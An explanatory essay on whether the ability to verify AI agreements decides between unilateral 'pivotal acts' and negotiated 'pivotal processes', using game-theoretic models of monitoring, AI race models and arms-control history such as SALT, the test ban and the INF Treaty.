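# Verification and the choice between negotiated and unilateral strategies for advanced AI

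## What are pivotal acts, pivotal processes and verification?

A pivotal act and a pivotal process are two proposed ways to get through the period when advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. In a pivotal act, one company or state does something so decisive, usually with its own AI system, that nobody else can cause the catastrophe afterwards. In a pivotal process, many companies and governments achieve the same result through many smaller steps. Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. It matters to the choice between the two because a pivotal process requires the parties to make promises to each other, and some of them are rivals.

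### The acute risk period and the two ways out of it

Writers on AI risk use the term "acute risk period." LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, applies it to all of the history in which someone could destroy civilization, whether by nuclear war or AI. Applied to AI alone, it is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The period doesn't end when one careful developer builds a safe system, because a careless developer can still build a dangerous one a year later.

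Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "pivotal act". In his entry on the term, now on LessWrong, he defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He keeps the definition narrow because he expects people to argue that their mildly useful projects are pivotal through a long chain of indirect effects. He compares the future to a deck of cards from which humanity draws until it gets an ace. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Raising the chance that the ace is red from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

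One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI system that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day outside would give them about 27 years of work. They would still have to solve the alignment problem (getting a powerful AI to do what its makers intend), and they might fail. He counts the act as pivotal anyway, because fifty people who had been racing everybody else would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

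Others often use the term more strictly, to mean a single decisive action by one actor that itself ends the acute risk period. By that definition, the fifty researchers would not qualify until they had succeeded. Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI that destroys every GPU (the type of chip that trains AI models) in the world, comes closer. He used it to show how much power such an act would take, and said he did not advocate it.

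In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to relying on one actor to bring about the whole change. He kept the goal, which he called a "pivotal outcome", and used "pivotal process" to mean reaching it through many institutions, none of which carries out a pivotal act on its own. His example is an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution built it and imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. The resulting equipment is the same in both cases, but who builds it and who consents to it differ.

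Whether anyone should plan a pivotal act at all is a separate dispute. In reply to the immune system proposal, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused to submit its computers. He meant these questions as an objection, but they are also a fair description of what a pivotal process would have to do.

### The parties, and what it means to be ahead

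Companies build most of the leading AI systems, so the first rivals to consider are companies within a single country. A government can bind them by law and inspect them. Nobody can do the same to the United States and China, the two states that most proposals focus on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses terms from computer security, calling the party that tries to show it is complying the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. A Prover can be a company or a government, but in an international agreement it would be a government, which would then have to constrain the companies on its territory.

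The two levels interact. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a government that puts all its own laboratories under one rule still has to fear a foreign program outside that rule. Gan examines Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

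People usually state a lead in months, but that number can mean different things. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best system is than the follower's. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped, which is what a government wants to know before it agrees to stop.

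In Gan's model, catch-up time is longer than the lag because the follower slows down as it closes the gap. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Once the leader halts, there is less and less left to pick up, and near the end only the follower's own, slower research remains. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then and its own research runs at a constant speed, catch-up time is the lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. With *u* at about 3.9, the multiplier is 2, so a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up. Gan takes the six months and the year from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not from measurements of a real lead, and works backwards to *u*.

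### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms controllers distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people conflate in everyday speech. Monitoring is collecting evidence. Verification is judging that evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgment at the political level. Enforcement is preventing violations or responding to them.

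States can gather evidence for verification with or without the other side's help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States and Russia got most of the information they needed from national technical means, such as satellites and intercepts, which a state can use without the other side's permission. Since the 1980s, their treaties have also required them to exchange data, notify each other of changes and admit inspectors.

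Agreements have differed in who judges compliance and who enforces it. In nuclear nonproliferation, as Baker and colleagues describe it, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no such agency. Each government collected its own evidence and decided whether the other was complying, and the two met in consultative bodies when something looked wrong. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers this approach to have been effective, so an agreement can have serious verification without an outside enforcer.

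For AI, verification and enforcement can overlap. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would block forbidden workloads, which would do both at once. They also note that refusing to cooperate with inspectors is itself evidence. In the nuclear case, a state that blocks an inspection is presumed to have something to hide.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. These mechanisms do not produce certainty. How much confidence is enough depends on what the party stands to lose if it is wrong.

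### What a checkable promise needs

Nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly. Suppose instead that two states each promise not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation. Each state needs five things to rely on the other's promise.

1. A defined quantity. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, though the parties could also count chips. Baker and colleagues set their own threshold for "large-scale" at thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. They also warn that a rule can be perfectly checkable and still miss its purpose, for instance if a model under the limit turns out to be dangerous.

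2. Something observable that tracks the quantity. An outsider cannot see operations. An outsider may be able to see chips, buildings and electricity use, and has to reason from those to the operations.

3. A known starting stock. If one state begins with a secret warehouse of chips, an exact count of every chip made afterwards proves little. Arms inspectors deal with this through baseline inspections, which establish a benchmark inventory, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* explains. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, owners would first declare their large clusters of chips and what they use them for. The Verifier would then have to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared uses obey the rules, and that nothing large is missing from the list.

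4. Detection in time. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat, the Congressional Research Service reports. This is a good deal weaker than catching every violation. For AI, the threat is a breakout, meaning an advance, secret or open, by a party that had agreed to hold back. Gan's condition is that the time to detect a secret breakout plus the time to restart one's own program must be shorter than the rival's catch-up time. If the rival needs twelve months, inspectors who take ten months to notice and a government that takes three to restart are too slow.

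5. An agreed consequence. In Gan's model the other side simply resumes development. Baker and colleagues list harsher options, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attacks. Detection alone does not deter anyone, because a country can get caught and still come out better off than if it had complied. The consequence also has to be one that the injured party would really carry out.

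### How developers make a model, and why chips are the visible part

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that combines them with the user's input. The weights start out random, so the model's first outputs are nonsense. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and, usually, months.

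Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model tries to solve a mathematics problem or write a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed and the chips compute answers for users, which engineers call inference.

All of these jobs use the same sort of chip. Gan divides a laboratory's compute, meaning its chips and processing, among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A chip can do only one of these at a time, but an observer can't tell which from the chip's existence alone. Reinforcement learning makes the division even harder to see from outside, because much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts. A count of chips is therefore much better evidence of what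 a country could train than of what it is training.

Chips are nonetheless easier to track than the other ingredients. Baker and colleagues argue that electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would be intrusive, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a search could easily miss them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a government can withhold a chip but can hardly withhold an idea that others have copied. The Board also estimates that the computing used to train leading models doubled roughly every six months over a decade. Developers of these models cannot do without chips, and few firms supply them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspecting the finished model would be less useful, since in the Board's view researchers cannot yet understand a model's inner workings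 well enough to prove anything about them to another party.

Even if chips are the best available thing to count, as this argument holds, counting them may be of limited use. Chips improve and algorithms need fewer of them, so each year a smaller cluster can reach the same capability. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to hold everyone below a fixed level of compute or capability indefinitely, and their methods do not necessarily cover small-scale uses at all. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors inside a data center can often do what remote devices cannot do yet, so how much can be verified depends partly on what rivals will let each other see.

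### The claim under test

The argument for treating verification as decisive is that a pivotal process requires many parties to hold back, or to build something, at roughly the same time. Each will do so only if it can rely on the others' promises, and rivals rely on promises only if they can check them. Without verification, rivals therefore cannot carry out a pivotal process, and anyone who still wants to end the acute risk period has to act alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the more cautious claim that the political feasibility of an agreement "can hinge" on whether states can tell that others comply.

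Cooperation might not always need verification. Baker and colleagues argue that states want verification when restraining themselves alone would leave them weaker and hardly any safer. But a government that thought its own AI program was the greatest danger to its people would have reason to stop the program regardless of what its rival did, and it could keep a promise to stop without checking whether its rival had stopped.

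The claim could also fail because verification might not be enough. Two rivals might race even if each could see everything the other was doing. In Gan's model, even when monitoring is good enough and cheap enough to support a pause, a race between the two countries remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. If the claim fails in both ways, verification is one of several things that help, and the choice between a pivotal act and a pivotal process depends largely on other factors, such as how frightened each side is of its own technology and how far ahead it believes itself to be.

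## Why would being able to check a rival change what is rational?

Two governments can both prefer a mutual pause to a race and still race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this happens even between states that are content with things as they are. No authority above them can hold them to a promise, so a policy that works well if the rival cooperates can bring disaster if it doesn't. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind.

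Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the main reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Each player is therefore tempted to defect as well as afraid that the other will, and in a single round the rational move is to defect whatever the other player does.

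Evidence about the rival is therefore more useful in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A hunter who can see the others at their posts has no reason to leave his own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who learns that the other is cooperating still gains by defecting, so checking changes the rational choice only if the side that discovers cheating can respond in a way that reduces the cheater's gain.

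A state that can check its rival also needs time to respond. In Jervis's account, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and move second. In the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, which Jervis mentions, opponents of a crash program thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got somewhat ahead, while advocates expected a catastrophe. He argues that inspection can ease the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of danger, though even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful.

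### Why both countries race when neither can check

In Gan's agreement game, two countries each decide whether to pause AI development or advance. Each gets the cooperation payoff *C* if both pause and the race payoff *R* if both advance. If only one advances and the other doesn't respond, the one that advanced gets the breakout payoff *T* and the one that paused gets *S*.

In the worked example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half the control, so the outcome is worth 3 to each if nobody causes a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

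| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its breakout goes unanswered (*T*) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (*C*) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (*R*) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (*S*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Both countries will advance whenever *T* is above *C* and *R* is above *S*.

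### How much monitoring deters a breakout

The game represents monitoring as a rate, *m*, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make about a country that was secretly advancing. A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, *w*, the period in which the other country can still act on the breakout. If it comes in time, the other country restarts its own program, and the cheating country gets *R* instead of *T*.

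Findings arrive at random. The chance that none arrives within *w* months is

*q* = e^(−*mw*).

A country that secretly advances gets *T* with probability *q* and *R* otherwise, so it can expect *qT* + (1 − *q*)*R*. If it complies, it gets *C*. Both countries pay for the monitoring in advance whether they comply or not, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

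*C* ≥ *qT* + (1 − *q*)*R*.

Subtracting *R* from both sides leaves *C* − *R* ≥ *q*(*T* − *R*), so the chance of getting away with it must be no higher than (*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*). Putting e^(−*mw*) back in place of *q* and taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterring a breakout requires a discovery rate of 0.0319 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, more than twice the length of the window, and would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time.

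A one-in-three chance of detection can deter a country from attempting a breakout. A country that gets 2.5 from cooperating gains only 0.7 if its breakout succeeds, and loses 1.5 if the breakout turns into an open race. Because the possible loss is about twice the possible gain, a 32 percent chance of losing is enough to make the gamble no better than complying. Similarly, police can deter speeding without stopping most speeding drivers if the fine is large compared with the minutes saved.

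If a government does try a breakout, because it misjudged the odds or because a new leader cares more about winning, it still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Gan gives a separate formula for a government that wants protection as well as deterrence. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level *β*, monitoring has to produce more than ln(1/*β*)/*w* findings a month, where *w* is the length of the breakout window in months. For a 10 percent chance and the same 12-month window, the threshold is 0.19 findings a month, six times what deterrence needs.

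### How much monitoring the countries would pay for

Neither country has to sign. Without an agreement each gets *R*, so a country will accept one only if *C*, less the cost of monitoring, is at least *R*. If each unit of monitoring costs *η*, the consent condition is

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

With a unit cost of 27, the ceiling is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Deterrence requires at least 0.0319, so an agreement is possible. At that rate, each country's payoff falls by 0.86 to 1.64, which is more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

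If the countries differ, the one that is harder to deter sets the minimum, and the one that will accept less of a burden sets the maximum. The need for both countries' consent also rules out the stronger protection described above. Even if both accepted the largest burden they were willing to bear, a breakout would still have about an even chance of succeeding. An agreement on these terms can make cheating unattractive, but a government that signs it still risks losing to a rival that cheats anyway.

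The room for agreement is small. Doubling the cost of monitoring lowers the ceiling to 0.028, below the level required for deterrence. Halving the window to six months raises the level required for deterrence to 0.064, above the ceiling. If the breakout payoff rose from 3.2 to above about 3.9 while the other payoffs stayed the same, no amount of monitoring would satisfy both conditions. Many people who worry about AI races believe an unanswered lead could be worth far more than that, since the winner might gain lasting control over everyone else.

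Better verification may also make a breakout less valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI hardware, compares agreements by how much they would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. It concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. In Gan's game, that would mean a lower *T*. The argument rests on a deliberately simple model and holds only while the verification mechanisms are uncompromised.

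### Monitoring leaves some need for trust

A mutual race remains an equilibrium even when both conditions hold, because a country that pauses while its rival races gets *R* when inspectors notice in time and *S* when they don't, and any mixture of the two is worse than *R*.

Monitoring does change the kind of game the countries are in. Take a rate of 0.04 findings a month, which lies between the minimum and the maximum. The payoffs that follow from Gan's formulas, before each country pays 1.08 for the monitoring, are these:

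| Choices | No monitoring | 0.04 findings a month |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This country advances, its rival pauses | 3.2 | 2.36 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| This country pauses, its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Each country now most prefers that both pause, and its second choice is to advance alone, as in the Stag Hunt. Neither is tempted to advance if it expects the other to pause, so the only remaining reason to advance is fear that the other will.

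Under the same payoffs, cooperation still requires some trust. At 0.04 findings a month, pausing is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 64 percent likely to pause. At the lowest rate that deters, the country would have to be certain that its rival will pause. At the highest rate the countries would pay for, the threshold falls to 36 percent. Verification therefore reduces the trust that cooperation requires without removing it, and monitoring beyond the minimum for deterrence is useful because it reduces that trust further.

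The claim that rivals cannot cooperate unless they can check each other is right in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where without monitoring each country races whatever it expects the other to do. But if a government already prefers to pause when its rival pauses, as in a Stag Hunt, it needs only enough confidence that the rival will do so. It might have this preference because it thinks winning a race to dangerous AI is worse than having no race. Inspection is one of several ways to give it that confidence.

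### The assumptions behind the result

The payoffs are the weakest part of the example. Gan chose them as illustrations and reports that there is no evidence for the values placed on survival and control. The 32 percent figure is therefore not a detection target for a real treaty, but the two conditions show what a government would have to estimate.

The threat to restart must also be credible. If monitoring finds a breakout in time, restarting is worth 1.0 to the injured country and waiting is worth 0.6, so it would restart. But a restart turns one dangerous program into two, and if a race is dangerous enough, the injured country would rather let the rival win. With the example's other numbers unchanged, this happens once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 percent. Monitoring then cannot deter a breakout, because the rival can work out that the injured country would not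 restart.

The problem appears in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month mutual pause. The leader would not restart at that level of risk. Its threat to do so becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. If full-speed development is much less dangerous to begin with, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth less. When Gan sets that danger at 25 percent, the countries would pay for the necessary monitoring for only the first few days. Fear of AI therefore makes countries more willing to pay for an agreement, but too much fear makes the threat that sustains the agreement less credible.

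A third assumption of the game is that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause does overtake the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, even after pausing for the full 36 months, because its research is much faster. The breakout payoff therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it against its rival before either one reaches the final level.

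Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm, and both governments see every finding. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and a mistaken finding could restart a race between two countries that had both kept their word. The game also covers only one round of decisions. Gan expects repeated renewal to make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today gives up later gains, but false findings and private monitoring could make it harder. Jervis similarly argued for dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaved before risking more.

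The game does not fully address two further complications. Growing computing power shortens the time to respond during a pause, and letting inspectors in can itself weaken a country's security.

### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

A separate group of models appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which knowing more about one's competitors often makes a disaster more likely.

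Each team in the model has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a team thinks it is to lose, from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

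When teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader decides how much caution to take based on how far ahead it is of the second team. It lowers its precautions until the second team would no longer gain by cutting its own further. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80 percent risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to be well ahead and takes more care. The risk is then high only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak.

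Making capabilities public can double the chance of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two teams are at maximum enmity and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then about 15 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 30 percent when both capabilities are public. It is zero if neither team knows even its own capability. Public knowledge can also lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when both are public.

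In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding a measure of how decisive a small lead is. When decisiveness is low, a weaker state may still win by chance, so a state gains little by giving up safety for slightly more speed. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

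Openness has two opposing effects. If two states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they discover that they are close, both cut corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. When decisiveness is 6, a state wins about 65 percent of the time if its lead is a tenth of what it would give up for full safety. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when researchers know what they have to do. That makes information about capability most dangerous in the final stage of a close race.

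They illustrate both effects with two races that began in the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. American planners believed they were behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup. Information had the opposite effect in the satellite race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Washington how close the two programs were, and the United States, which had given its own program low priority, launched a satellite four months later.

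These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are poor tests of the model. The researchers chose them as illustrations and acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. They also cite earlier work in which a wider gap raises rather than lowers the risk when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology.

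### Knowing capability and knowing compliance

The race models and the agreement game deal with different kinds of information. In the race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state learns how strong its rival is. It can't promise to stop and decides only how carefully to race. In Gan's agreement game, a state learns whether its rival has broken a promise.

If a government has no agreement with its rival and is told that the rival could match its best AI system within four months, it has a reason to hurry. If it is told instead that the rival has trained no new models since both sides agreed to pause, it has one less reason to hurry, whether the rival is four months or two years behind. The finding that openness can be dangerous is therefore not evidence against verification. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this when they note that secrecy can get in the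 way of building trust and reaching agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues do too, writing that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can make their own behavior depend on what the other does.

*The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between a leader and a laggard, describes one such agreement, in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. To offer that bargain, a leader would want to know how capable the laggard is, since that determines what the promise is worth. It would also want to know whether the laggard is keeping the promise.

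The same inspection often supplies both kinds of information. An inspector who counts a country's AI chips to check a limit also learns roughly what the country could train if it abandoned the limit. That knowledge does little harm while the agreement holds. If the agreement collapses, the two countries race with a better idea of how close they are, and under high decisiveness that makes the race more dangerous than if they had never let inspectors in. In the agreement game, a more dangerous race lowers *R*. A somewhat lower *R* strengthens the agreement, because both countries have more to lose from a breakdown, but if *R* falls below *S*, neither would carry out its threat to restart. Negotiators can reduce this risk by designing checks that confirm a limit has been kept and reveal as little else as possible.

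## Why have rivals often refused to be checked?

In Gan's game, the only limit on how much monitoring two rivals will accept is its cost. But states have refused inspectors even though they are cheap compared with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which they call the transparency–security trade-off: a country that reveals enough to prove it is keeping a promise may also show its rival how to beat it.

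In 2016, the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces, mostly without agreed limits. In principle, two rivals could agree to the outcome an arms race would have produced and save the money. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other would cheat in secret, can't be complete, because a country that wanted to prove it wasn't building weapons could let its rival inspect. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how much the subject matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

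### How much openness a deal can bear

In their model, one country, the builder, could secretly develop a new weapon, and another, the monitor, wants to prevent that. In each round, the monitor either offers the builder terms for settling their dispute or takes a costly step of its own, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. If the monitor makes an offer, the builder decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to start building in secret. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both countries can build.

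A secret attempt costs *k* and succeeds in that round with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the builder is open. Under a deal, the builder promises not to build and gets better terms in return. It will keep the promise if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

*S* is what the two countries save by avoiding weapons and conflict, and so the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The builder loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the monitor detects a failed attempt. *G* is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than if the monitor caught and punished it. *δ* is a little below 1 and discounts gains and losses that arrive a round later. The left side is what the builder expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

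The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*. The builder has to let inspectors in only if the monitor's own spies and satellites fall short of that minimum. Once it does, the monitor may learn enough to make an attack worthwhile. A deal has to give the monitor at least what it could gain by attacking while the builder is open, and the builder at least what it could gain by shutting the inspectors out and building the weapon. Past a certain degree of openness, those two amounts add up to more than there is to share, so *τ* also has a maximum. When the maximum is below the minimum, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

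If inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating at once, so the monitoring side would be no worse off than without a deal. The same holds in Gan's game if detection is certain and free.

### Refusals in Iraq and in interwar Europe

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to confirm that Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, mostly at the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States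 was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq was actually hiding information about how to reach Saddam. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, since a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have kept trying even after learning that he had no weapons.

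Between the two world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces. A country could quickly turn civilian aircraft factories to military production, so outsiders could not check such limits without inspections. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had run them in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and both Britain and France thought they were effective. But Britain would not accept them at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote in 1932 that the shortage was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had also guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown France how little that guarantee was worth. Inspections could therefore have weakened Britain's position even if no inspecting country ever attacked it.

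### Limits that states could check from outside

The same governments did limit battleships, in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The Admiralty expected small excesses in tonnage to escape notice but did not think they mattered.

Coe and Vaynman explain SALT I, the 1972 agreement that capped American and Soviet long-range missiles, in much the same way. Similar talks had failed in 1964, before satellites could watch missile silos reliably. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the Soviet Union rejected inspections for SALT I because it feared espionage. Both the naval treaties and SALT I were possible because each side could already check the other without asking for access.

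In the negotiations over nuclear tests, outside monitoring covered only part of what the parties wanted to ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, as Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026), so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20. In November 1961, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies." After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept inspections, but the Arms Control Association reports that he would allow only two or three. In February 1963, the United States lowered its request to seven.

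Neither Moscow's offer of three inspections nor Washington's request for seven was a scientific finding. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 comment in the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, pointed out that Washington, by asking for only seven, had conceded that a treaty needed few inspections, and that Moscow, by offering three, had conceded that a few would do it no harm. The two sides still could not agree on a number.

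On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would allow no inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing. He reported in a telegram, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that the two Western governments would accept a nuclear test ban "in three environments without inspection, as a first step." These were the atmosphere, outer space and under water. The governments signed 21 days later, and underground testing continued. ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, notes that the Western powers had long favored a partial ban as the alternative to a complete one, because they feared that an unverifiable agreement would set a bad precedent.

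The superpowers had also stopped nuclear testing for nearly three years without agreeing on how to verify a ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US–Soviet cooperation, counts this informal moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a success that ended in failure. Inspections would not have prevented Moscow from resuming tests in September 1961, because it did so openly.

### Treaties that let inspectors in

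The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could easily miss these missiles, which were small and moved on trucks. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet inspectors.

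In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another such instrument, which inspectors used to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. The two looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. These are forms of managed access, in which the inspected state lets inspectors in but controls what they see, so that they can answer the agreed question and learn little else. The American negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations.

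Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. They concluded that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the generals without affecting the balance of power.

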